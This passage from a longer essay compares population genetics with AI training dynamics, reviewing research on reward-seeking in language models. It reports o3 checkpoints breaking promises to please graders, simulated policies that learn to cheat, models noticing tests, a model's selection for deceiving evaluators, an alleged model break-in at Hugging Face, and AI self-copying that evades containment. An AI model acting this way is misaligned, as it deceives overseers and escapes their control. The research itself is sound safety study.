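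A toy model from Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrates how much depends on that rule. In the model, a policy chooses among a few actions, and the probability π of each depends on an adjustable parameter. Standard reinforcement learning raises each parameter at a rate proportional to π multiplied by the action's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. If actions a and b both earn the highest reward r*, and the average reward is r̄, then

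$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=(\pi_a-\pi_b)(r^*-\bar r)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever a is the more common of the two, so a's lead grows even though both actions are equally good. If a starts at 30% and b at 10%, their ratio starts at three to one and keeps rising for as long as some worse action remains. In the simplest biological models of selection, two types with equal fitness grow at the same rate, so their ratio would stay at three to one apart from chance. The Price equation holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which one will occur.

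Chance also affects the outcome, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled answers. When Geodesic simulated this from a starting point where the two best actions were equally likely, separate runs had very different outcomes, depending on which action came up more often in the first few updates. Larger samples and smaller updates reduced the differences between runs. Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that large language models behave this way.

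### The claim that varied training favours reward-seeking

One argument about AI risk went from a toy model to an experiment and an attempted replication within a year. It concerns reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the training grader will reward, rather than on the task as intended. According to the argument, more varied training is more likely to produce a reward-seeker, because a trick that works on one kind of task is useless on others, but working out what the grader rewards could help on nearly all of them.

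Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each without the other. An AI system that learned to spin a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model that considers faking its test results, and decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking. That model behaves well, but it might stop if it concluded that nobody was checking.

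*Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, put the argument about variety into a mathematical toy model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or doesn't, and the AI being trained has a separate skill level for each approach. Training makes the more successful approach more common. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it, and what the AI learns on one task partly carries over to similar ones. Both skills have the same ceiling, so the AI can perform perfectly without reasoning about the reward. On a single task, reward-seeking can win because it starts out more effective, or because it improves fast enough to overtake the alternative.

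A simple calculation shows why variety in training tasks might matter. Suppose reward-seeking starts in one attempt in a thousand. Its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between attempts that involve it and attempts that don't, is then about −6.9. If its advantage on a single task adds 2 to the log-odds before ordinary skill catches up, reward-seeking ends up in only about 0.7% of attempts. Now suppose there are 26 tasks, and that training on each of the other 25 adds a tenth as much as training on the task itself. The total addition is 2 × (1 + 25 × 0.1) = 7, and reward-seeking ends up in slightly more than half of all attempts.

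This calculation assumes that ordinary skills don't carry over between tasks at all. If they carried over equally well, they would catch up 3.5 times sooner, and the extra tasks would make no difference. Taylor's model of altruism contained a similar cancellation.

The simulations in *Physics of RL* let tasks differ in how similar they are, how quickly the model learns them and how skilled it is at the start. More varied tasks made reward-seeking more likely, as long as it gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as direct skills did. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed to take over, and the boundary was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The post presents this as a hypothesis and describes several of its modeling assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including that attempts divide sharply into two kinds and that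 getting better at one approach never helps with the other.

In the comments, one reader wanted the model to include a cost for acquiring each skill. Another suggested that drives specific to one context might make the best strategies there easier to find and learn. One also pointed out that arithmetic transfers very well between tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. This limits the verbal argument considerably, since varied training should favour anything useful in many places, including real competence. Variety would favour reward-seeking in particular only if thinking about the grader offered something that general competence does not.

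The post also explains how to test the model. Researchers would take a small language model, choose tasks on which reasoning about reward helps, and fine-tune it until such reasoning is common enough for a short training run to reinforce. They would train on single tasks first, to check the predicted curves and measure how well each skill transfers. Then they would train on several tasks at once to see whether reward-seeking could start at a lower frequency and still take over.

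### Measuring beliefs about the grader

A test like this needs a way to recognise reward-seeking. If the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that serves users. Some models reason explicitly about their graders, but a model can also act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes and observing whether its behaviour changes to match. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used a language model to write thousands of documents set in a fictional world, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers code that builds lists in a single compact expression, while users prefer explicit loops. In another set, the preferences are reversed.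 The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the code. The documents described only what each party preferred and never how AI models responded, so that the models had no example to imitate.

The opposing preferences are needed to resolve an ambiguity the researchers found in early trials. A model that learns only that the grader likes compact code may infer that users like it too, and write it to serve them. As OpenAI explains in its account of the method, a single instilled belief does not reveal reward-seeking. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might find them implausible there or recognise a test.

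They validated the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. This check was needed because a method that always pointed to the grader couldn't show whom a model had learned to please.

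The main experiment used checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. In some copies of the test, documents said that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In other copies, they said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task.

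| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader favours completion | Promises broken if the grader favours honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For their coding-style tests, the researchers compare log-odds instead of percentages, since a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. By that measure, the difference in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The documents about completion did not make the late checkpoint much less honest, since its rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed the same checkpoint more, leading it to keep almost all its promises.

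The tendency to side with the grader over users or leadership also trended upward during the run across 14 coding tests with harmless style choices, though more strongly on some tests than others. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

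Højmark and colleagues varied the supposed cause directly, so their experiment goes beyond what biologists can learn by counting sons in figs. They still can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party, and they limit their conclusions to tasks like the ones they tested.

The o3 experiment supports a narrower claim than the one about variety, because the researchers compared checkpoints with different amounts of training, not more and less varied training. The checkpoints also come from one run, so they amount to a single case of training, even though each percentage in the table is based on roughly 300 attempts.

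### A general framework and a failed replication

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) addresses variety more directly. The paper, by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. Holding computation fixed separates the effect of variety from the effect of more training, which a comparison of early and late checkpoints can't do.

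The paper reports that the framework was verified across different training pipelines and models. The framework is meant to provide measurements that give people common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that dominate discussion of how traits change in training. Researchers can measure the disputed quantities during training.

A day later, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed replication of the contrastive experiment. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on tasks whose answers a program can check. The replication, a project for the ARENA 9.0 course, used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Højmark and colleagues had found that o3 had a growing tendency to side with the grader, but Olmo 3 showed no such trend.

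The two setups differ in ways that could explain the result. Olmo's developers gave it supervised training and training on preferences between answers before the reinforcement learning, whereas the o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training. Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably also smaller and less varied than a frontier company's. If so, *Physics of RL* would predict less reward-seeking in Olmo, and the null result would fit the theory. But someone would have to measure how varied both training programmes were to establish that. Without that measurement, the theory can explain any outcome after the fact, which Hamilton's formula could not.

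The instilled beliefs might also have failed to affect Olmo's behaviour. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues found that models could state the new beliefs when asked but often did not apply them to coding tasks, so they had to change their procedure to make the beliefs more prominent. Because vigji published the code, the documents and every test output, other researchers can check for this problem.

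Olmo's training did increase at least one related trait. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measures how often the model writes that it may be undergoing a test. This was rare during pretraining, at about 1%. It rose substantially with supervised training, fell sharply with preference training and rose again with reinforcement learning. Two versions of the model, separated only by about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, differ on this measure by roughly a factor of two. Noticing a test is different from trying to please its grader, so this result is compatible with the failed replication. But it does mean that Olmo's reinforcement learning was strong enough to change how the model reasons about tests.

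An experiment could settle whether variety in training tasks increases reward-seeking, and by how much. Researchers would train copies of one model on either few or many kinds of task, with the same amount of computation, and repeat each condition several times. They would then apply the contrastive measure to the results. A laboratory with modest resources could run a small version of this experiment in far less time than the thirteen years between Hamilton's formula and Werren's test of it in wasps.

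### Copies, reruns and records

AI researchers can make exact copies of their subjects, which field biologists cannot do. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint on opposite documents, so the copies had identical histories before that training. Kettlewell's pale and dark moths, by contrast, might have differed in more than colour.

Researchers can also have complete records of a run. They can calculate an output's weight in the Price equation by running the same text through the model before and after an update and dividing the new probability by the old one. Majerus, by contrast, spent years counting surviving moths to estimate one difference in fitness. When developers save checkpoints from every stage, as Olmo's did, others can measure a trait years later that nobody had thought of at the time.

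Finally, researchers can repeat a training run from the same starting point. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times. Every run used the same prompts in the same order, and the reward was the model's own rating of its answer from 0 to 9, requested with one of two follow-up questions. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba. The trained models gave a wide range of identities, including the rival model Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Some claimed to have feelings, which the original model had always denied, although many had also acquired a habit of answering yes to every question.

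Training with an outside grader should leave less room for such differences, because the reward then depends on something other than the model's grading of itself. Still, 60 runs diverged from identical starting points, so a trend from one run is hard to trust, as Geodesic's simulations also suggested. With enough reruns, a researcher can estimate how often a trait appears. Zhong could do that many reruns because the model was small and the run was short. A company is unlikely to train a frontier model 60 times, and outsiders usually can't see its checkpoints. The o3 experiment was possible because OpenAI took part in it.

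### Later systems and harm in the world

All of these experiments sample systems that already exist. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in later systems, as companies expand reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their own situation. One of Geodesic's simulations shows why it is risky to extrapolate even from a shorter run to a longer one. In it, honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and cheating always earns 1. A policy that rarely cheats at first learns to work honestly, so training would seem to have gone well if the simulation stopped there. With enough further training, the same policy turns to cheating. Models that help design their successors would raise a further problem, because selection could then act on whole systems as well as on their outputs.

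The runs also don't sample every situation that a model might meet after training. In another of Geodesic's simulations, policies with different mixtures of aligned and misaligned motives learn a task in exactly the same way, and their success rates differ only when the situation changes. The contrastive method can reveal some of these differences because it creates a conflict, absent from normal training, between the grader and other parties, but researchers have to think of that conflict first.

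The sample also contains no real-world harm. A broken promise in a coding test hurts nobody, and the Price equation measures how common a trait is, not what it leads to. In one real incident, AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Meinke attributes this to reward-seeking. Since training had presumably never rewarded such a break-in, Meinke argues that the models arrived at it by pursuing a high score. If that is right, reward-seeking can lead to harm outside a test, but one incident doesn't show how often. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many reward-seeking models had similar opportunities, what access they had and how many caused no trouble.

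## Whether the mechanism stays the same

Measurements of today's training runs help predict later systems only if traits keep passing from one version to the next in much the same way. Biologists have a rule for how living things inherit traits. Before they found it, they relied on a wrong rule that badly misled them about what natural selection could do.

### Blending inheritance and Jenkin's objection

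Darwin did not know how heredity works. Like most naturalists of his time, he largely assumed that it blends, so that a child's traits fall midway between its parents'. Let the parents' values for some trait, such as height, be X and Y, drawn independently from a population with variance V. The child's value is (X + Y)/2, so the variance among children is

$$\frac{V+V}{4}=\frac{V}{2}$$

Blending therefore halves the variation in every generation. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of the original variation remains, so natural selection has almost nothing to act on.

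In an 1867 review of *On the Origin of Species*, the Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin on the assumption that offspring blend their parents' traits. An individual with a rare favourable trait has to mate with an ordinary partner, so under blending its children have half of its advantage, its grandchildren a quarter, and so on. Suppose that one such individual leaves four surviving offspring where others leave two, and that a descendant with half the trait has half the advantage. The table compares blending with the rule Gregor Mendel found in peas, under which a parent passes on an allele whole or not at all. Under Mendel's rule, a carrier's four children include two carriers on average, each with the full advantage.

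| Generation | Trait left in each descendant, blending | Total over all descendants, blending | Carriers of the allele, Mendel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3.75 | 8 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 4.76 | 1,024 |

Under blending, the total never reaches 4.8, so in a population of a million the variant would raise the average by less than five millionths of its own size, however long selection continued. Under Mendel's rule, the number of copies of the allele keeps doubling while it is rare.

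Darwin took the objection seriously, and in later editions he relied more on small differences that many individuals share. But blending erodes these differences too. Fisher pointed out in 1930 that for variation to stay constant under blending, half of it would have to be new in every generation.

Jenkin's reasoning was valid, so checking its logic would not have exposed his mistake, which was the premise that parents' traits blend in their offspring. Mendel had already published evidence against that premise in 1866. When he crossed white-flowered peas with purple-flowered ones, white flowers disappeared in the first generation and returned undiluted in the second. Biologists overlooked his paper until 1900.

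### Hardy's correction

People who knew the right rule could still be wrong about its consequences. In 1908 the mathematician G. H. Hardy replied to a remark, attributed to the statistician Udny Yule, that three people in four should end up with short fingers (brachydactyly) unless something counteracted the tendency. The remark was based on the fact that short fingers are a dominant trait, meaning that one copy of the allele is enough to produce them.

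Let the dominant allele A have frequency p and the other allele, a, have frequency q = 1 − p. If people mate at random, the three possible combinations have these frequencies in the next generation:

$$AA:\ p^2,\qquad Aa:\ 2pq,\qquad aa:\ q^2$$

All the alleles of AA individuals are A, and so are half of those of Aa individuals, so the new frequency of A is p² + pq = p(p + q) = p, the same as before. If p is 0.1, 1% of people are AA, 18% are Aa and 81% are aa. The share with short fingers stays at 19% unless selection, mutation, migration or chance changes it.

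Hardy's example starts with one person with two copies of the allele for every 10,000 people with none. In the next generation, 20,001 people in 100,020,001 have short fingers, or about two in 10,000, and the proportion then stops changing. The three-to-one ratio appears only when p is one half, as it is when a breeder crosses two hybrid peas. The remark rested on this unstated condition, carried over from the breeding experiment.

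By the same formula, the number of A alleles a person carries has variance 2pq. This is 0.18 in the first example and stays 0.18 in every later generation, which answers Jenkin's objection.

Mendel's rule has exceptions, including wasps and driving X chromosomes, and bacteria pick up genes from other species. But the wasps' own rule has stayed the same long enough for theorists to correct Hamilton's formula for it once and keep using the result. Rules of inheritance also evolve, though far more slowly than the frequencies of most alleles. For example, fifty generations of selection changed the peppered moth's colour but not how it inherits colour.

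### Why biological populations settle down

Harris's theory of AIs that design their successors starts from a biological model with selection and mutation. Type m reproduces at a rate fₘ, its fitness, and one of its offspring is of type n with probability Qₙₘ. Put the fitnesses on the diagonal of a matrix F and the probabilities into a matrix Q. If y lists the abundance of each type, then

$$y(t+1)=A\,y(t),\qquad A=QF$$

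F multiplies each type by its fitness, and Q then distributes the offspring among the types. Suppose there are two types, with fitness 2 and 1, and one offspring in ten mutates to the other type:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.8&0.1\\0.2&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

In a population that starts with only the fitter type, that type's share falls to 90%, then 86%, then 84%. In a population that starts without it, its share rises to 10%, then 25%, then 42%. Both populations approach 82% because mutation runs in both directions, so each type keeps replenishing the other. This mixture is the leading eigenvector of A, and its growth factor, 1.82, is the population's average fitness.

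Average fitness fell from 2 to 1.82 in the first population, so selection does not always raise fitness, even in biology. Fisher's theorem that selection always raises fitness holds only without mutation.

The mutation rule can determine which type wins. Harris considers types spread around a peak of high fitness, with mutation scattering the offspring. In the two-dimensional case, a peak only as wide as a typical mutation loses 62% of its height, while one with ten times the variance loses 27%, so the broader peak wins even if the narrow one is 50% taller. Harris cites an experiment on viruses that supports this prediction. Such experiments depend on the viruses mutating in much the same way from one generation to the next.

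### Programs that design their successors

An AI that designs its successor need not make small or random changes, and the successor is unlikely to design the original again. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs on an infinite tree. Each program branches into the successors it might design, and no path leads back. Q now contains the probability that a program designs each of its possible successors, and F contains the computing resources that people allocate to each program's descendants. In the model, people control F but not Q, because they can refuse to run a successor but cannot choose which one an AI proposes.

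The population can no longer settle into a fixed mixture, because every generation consists of programs that have never existed before. Harris replaces the steady state with a number for each program, its lineage exponent. Let Zₙ(s) be the total size of program n's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

when this limit exists. Each generation multiplies the lineage by the average fitness of its current members, so the exponent is the geometric mean of those averages over time. A lineage that alternates between average fitnesses of 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2. It loses to a lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2, although its ordinary average is 2.5. When one of two lineages has the higher exponent, its share of the two tends to 100%.

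Suppose a first program designs two successors, A and B, which start with equal shares. A and the next two generations of its descendants have a fitness of 3, but later generations have a fitness of only 1.1. Every program in B's lineage has a fitness of 1.5.

| Generation | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.4 | 89% |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 76% |
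| 10 | 53 | 58 | 48% |
| 20 | 136 | 3,325 | 4% |

The exponents are 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B eventually takes over. Someone who measured fitness during the first three generations would have predicted the opposite. In the biological model, measuring A once is enough to calculate the whole future. In the AI model, researchers could run one program thousands of times to learn what it tends to design, but its successors will have their own design probabilities. Researchers can still check the logic of the equations, but to test them empirically they would have to measure programs that nobody has designed yet.

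Fitness need not rise in this model without further assumptions. If every program designs exactly one successor, half as fit as itself, average fitness falls toward zero because there are no alternatives to select from.

An upward tendency returns if programs can copy themselves unchanged, because this gives part of the population the faithful inheritance that biology already had. Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. He then proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value and that nearly the whole population ends up close to it. Suppose the limit is 2 and η is 0.1. Locked copies of a program with fitness 1.9 multiply by 1.9 each generation. Unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring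 to locking, so they can multiply by at most 1.8. The share of programs that still design anything new therefore shrinks toward zero.

A weaker condition requires only that some of a program's successors be at least as fit as it is, and they need not be locked. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can still fluctuate forever. If fitness has no upper limit, locking is not enough, because programs with zero fitness can then keep reappearing in large numbers.

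### Selection for deception

Harris applies the locking theorem to a case in which people reward both real usefulness and the appearance of it. A program's fitness is then the sum of a part earned by usefulness and a part earned by deceiving evaluators:

$$f_n=f_u(u_n)+f_d(d_n)$$

The contributions of usefulness and deception to fitness both approach their maximum. If usefulness can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, the population approaches programs with fitness 12. The ratio of honest programs with fitness 10 to these programs falls by a sixth each generation, and after ten generations it is 16% of what it was.

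The proof assumes that programs can approach both maxima at once, and Harris notes that this does not follow from the two limits separately. If the most deceptive programs could earn at most 7 for usefulness, their total would be at most 9, and an honest program that scored 10 would beat them. So the result depends on how much usefulness a program gives up by deceiving, which nobody has measured for AIs that design their successors. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment to decide which programs reproduce. That would remove selection for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

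High fitness does not guarantee safety either. If a single bad program is enough to cause a catastrophe, expected harm can be unlimited even as the share of bad programs tends to zero.

Harris notes that programs in the model do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs in response to rivals or people, and that people do not react to the programs. Programs also cannot combine code from two lineages or reuse part of an earlier system. Omitting this kind of borrowing matters for current AI, because developers routinely take methods, data and code from one another.

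### Breeding or going feral

Harris leaves people in control of which programs reproduce. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal PNAS that people could lose that control. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They expect selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception. Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction, between domestication and going feral. Both groups think uncontrolled reproduction would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close current AI is to it.

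The breeder and ecosystem scenarios require different models. For a breeder scenario, a modeller can write fitness as a function of what people want and what they can detect. In an ecosystem, a program's fitness also depends on which other programs are present. Tierra, for example, is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and a parasite does well only while hosts are common. A fixed matrix F cannot represent this dependence, so the modeller needs equations in which fitness changes with the composition of the population, as in predator-prey models.

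Some systems have features of both. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites a coding agent chosen from an archive, and the new version's test scores largely determine whether it has offspring. Müller and colleagues see this as a move toward an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the coding tests. In Harris's notation, the agents have some influence over Q while people still set F, so the example supports Harris's combination of the two scenarios better than either scenario alone.

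Müller and colleagues also argue that when anyone can download and modify a model, many users shape its fitness, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares this to medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of breeders shaped in many directions without a central plan. This is a fair reason to expect variety, but a trait that helps a program with nearly all users, such as seeming more useful than it is, could still spread everywhere. A formal model with many selectors therefore has to include the preferences they share.

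Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour alone, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this carries some risk but answers that dog breeders worked this way for millennia. The arithmetic supports Müller and colleagues. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, 100,000 independent tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A breeder then usually can't tell the safe variant from the unsafe one, and so can't select between them. Dog breeders faced the same limit, but a rare failure in one dog could not do much damage.

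The reply also cites reports of AI systems copying themselves without being explicitly told to, and treats this as a possible route from breeding to an ecosystem. A model of that route would need both sets of equations and the rate at which systems escape from breeding into the ecosystem. The escaped population would also evolve in response to control, because any imperfect containment favours the programs that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this point but expects an arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them.

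Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. Modellers also need such thresholds to tell which equations fit a given system.

The transmission rule might also differ from Harris's. Stuff reports that Müller and colleagues compare future AI to organisms that acquire genes from others instead of depending on the right mutation to occur. A language model might predict which functions it needs to replicate, then find code for them and incorporate it. A program built that way has several parents, so it has no single place on Harris's tree.

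### How fast training methods change

People still largely determine how one model leads to the next, through the architecture, the data, the rewards and the order of the training stages. These methods are changing quickly. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Three years at that rate would reduce it 216-fold.

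Training can become more efficient without changing the transmission rule. If a new method produces the same traits with a sixth of the computation, a modeller only has to rescale the time axis. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one large improvement came in 2017–2018, when developers replaced an older kind of neural network with the transformer, and another came in 2022, when they corrected a mistaken rule for scaling up training. That correction changed what developers could achieve with a given budget, but it gave no particular behaviour an obvious new advantage.

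Large-scale reinforcement learning adds a training stage in which reward selects among a model's outputs. The capabilities index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to this kind of training. If the timing is not a coincidence, measurements of a trait in 2023 models predate the stage that may now affect that trait most.

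The change may also have reached different companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observed in November 2026 that progress on OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 but on Anthropic's only in late 2025, and that each company's rate roughly doubled once. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, or AI coding agents may have begun to speed up its research. For a modeller, the first explanation would mean a new stage of selection, while the second would mean that AI systems were taking over some of the design work, as in Harris's model.

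Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the mechanism stays the same. The evaluator METR had unusual access to Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Biologists could learn Mendel's rule without relying on a company that had a reason to keep it secret.

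OpenAI and Anthropic have both published curves of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It can therefore fall smoothly while the later stage, which does more to shape how a model behaves, changes completely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting a more relevant measure, how much AI research AI itself performs. Tracked over time, this would indicate how quickly development is approaching the situation Harris assumes, in which programs design their own successors.

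### Regularities that outlast a design

A modeller could reply that these details don't matter much, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more common whatever the architecture. Biology partly supports this. Darwin was right that selection changes populations even though he was wrong about heredity, and breeders had changed animals for thousands of years without any theory of heredity. Even in Jenkin's case, the favourable variant moved the average in the direction selection favoured.

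The wrong rule's error was in the amount, which was off by a factor of more than 200 after ten generations. Selection by reward leaves a similar gap. It explains why a model learns to follow hints that are usually right, but not whether the habit will survive the next stage of training. Olmo 3's tendency to mention that it might be being tested rose at some stages of training and fell at another, and nobody could have derived that pattern from the principle that training reinforces what it rewards.

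Results that depend on a few explicit conditions may last longer. Hardy's formula applies to both peas and people because it requires only random mating and Mendel's rule. Harris's result on deception also doesn't depend on a particular architecture. It requires locked copies, a limit on fitness, a reward for deception that adds to the reward for usefulness, and programs that can approach the maximum of both. When training methods change, researchers could check whether those conditions still hold instead of deriving the result again.

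Selection by reward could become less important. If AI systems wrote their successors directly instead of training them on rewards, a successor's traits would depend more on what the earlier system wrote and less on reward.

Researchers can test how durable a regularity is before relying on it. For example, Soubki and colleagues found a link between a feature's initial correlation with reward and its later activity. Researchers could measure this link for one training method, write down a prediction for the next method before developers adopt it, and compare the prediction with the result. If the predictions held across several such changes, that would justify some confidence about the next one, though less if the new method left the design to an AI.

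## Which quantities describe the system

A researcher who writes down a prediction about the next training method has to decide which quantities it concerns. Population geneticists faced the same decision, and Lewontin's 1974 book gave two tests for it. The first, dynamic sufficiency, is that the present values of the state variables determine their next values under the model's rules. The second is that observers can measure those variables, and the constants in the rules, accurately enough to tell rival explanations apart.

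### Two genes and a missing variable

Allele frequencies can fail the first test as soon as two genes interact. Imagine organisms that each carry one copy of two genes. The first gene has alleles A and a, the second has B and b, and all four alleles have a frequency of 0.5. Organisms with both A and B have a fitness of 1.2, everyone else has a fitness of 1, and offspring are exact copies of a single parent. If a fraction x of the population carries AB, and A has frequency p, its next frequency is

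$$p'=\frac{p+0.2x}{1+0.2x}$$

| Starting population | Fraction with AB (x) | A's frequency one generation later |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally common | 0.25 | 0.524 |
| Only AB and ab | 0.50 | 0.545 |
| Only Ab and aB | 0 | 0.500 |

All three rows start with the same allele frequencies, so nobody could predict their different futures from those frequencies alone. The missing variable is D, the association between the genes, which is x minus the product of the frequencies of A and B. It is 0 in the first population, 0.25 in the second and −0.25 in the third. With D and the two allele frequencies, a modeller can calculate every later generation.

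For sexual reproduction, the rules also need a constant for the rate at which it reshuffles the combinations. After one more generation in the second population, A reaches 0.590 if the combinations stay together and 0.581 if reproduction reshuffles them freely.

For a single gene, allele frequencies are enough to describe a population if mating is random, as Hardy assumed. Otherwise, a modeller has to track how many individuals have two copies of an allele, one copy, or none. Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman argued in 2008 that most models of sexual populations have to move back and forth between alleles and whole genotypes, and that those steps often rely on unstated assumptions.

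Measurement is easier with fewer variables, so the two tests conflict. Twenty genes with two alleles each have 20 allele frequencies, but their combinations have 1,048,575 independent frequencies, more than any field study could estimate. Biologists usually assume that most genes are nearly independent, and they can check this for a few pairs at a time.

### The dispute over fitness

Fitness appears in almost every model of selection, but biologists have never fully agreed on what it means. If it meant the number of offspring a type actually leaves, "fitter types leave more offspring" would be true by definition and explain nothing. *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Mills and Beatty, 1979) instead defines fitness as a disposition, the number of offspring a type can be expected to leave. Under this definition, a fitter type can still leave fewer offspring because of bad luck.

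The expected number of offspring does not always determine which type spreads. Suppose type X has two offspring at age one and then dies, while type Y has three at age two and then dies. If all the young survive, X doubles every year and Y multiplies by only about 1.73, so X takes over despite having fewer offspring. If 40% of the young of each type survive, X multiplies by 0.8 a year and Y by about 1.10, so Y takes over, even though the ratio of their expected surviving offspring is still two to three.

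Ariew and Lewontin (2004), in *The Confusions of Fitness*, argued that biologists use "fitness" for two different ideas. Darwin's fitness is how well an organism suits its way of life, which is supposed to explain why it succeeds. In population genetics, fitness is a number that measures how fast a type reproduces. They thought no single scale connects the two.

Even the conditions for natural selection vary from one textbook statement to another, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) discusses in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. One version, by the biologist John Endler, predicts a change between parents and offspring only if the population is not at equilibrium. This matters for Hendrycks's argument, because a population can meet Lewontin's three conditions and stay the same. For example, half of a population might score 1 on some trait and leave 1.2 offspring each, while the other half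 score 0 and leave 0.8 each. The first half then produce 60% of the next generation. If those offspring average 5/6 and the rest score 0, the population average stays at 0.5.

Modelling continued because each theorist could state what they were counting in a particular model. Taylor counted offspring weighted by relatedness, Hamilton counted daughters and the matings of sons, and Majerus counted moths that survived the morning. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* defines a type's fitness, relative to the average, as the factor by which selection multiplies its frequency. The weights that Soubki and colleagues used for outputs work the same way.

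That definition is enough to derive a 1957 result of Haldane's. While a better allele spreads, average fitness is lower than it would be if everyone had the allele. With weak selection in the simplest models, these shortfalls add up over the generations to −ln p₀, where p₀ is the allele's starting frequency, or about 4.6 for an allele that starts at 1%. The total does not depend on the strength of selection, because a smaller advantage means a smaller shortfall for a longer time. The derivation works for organisms, hairstyles or hypotheses. But like the Price equation, the definition yields no forecast without fitnesses obtained from elsewhere.

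### METR's time horizon

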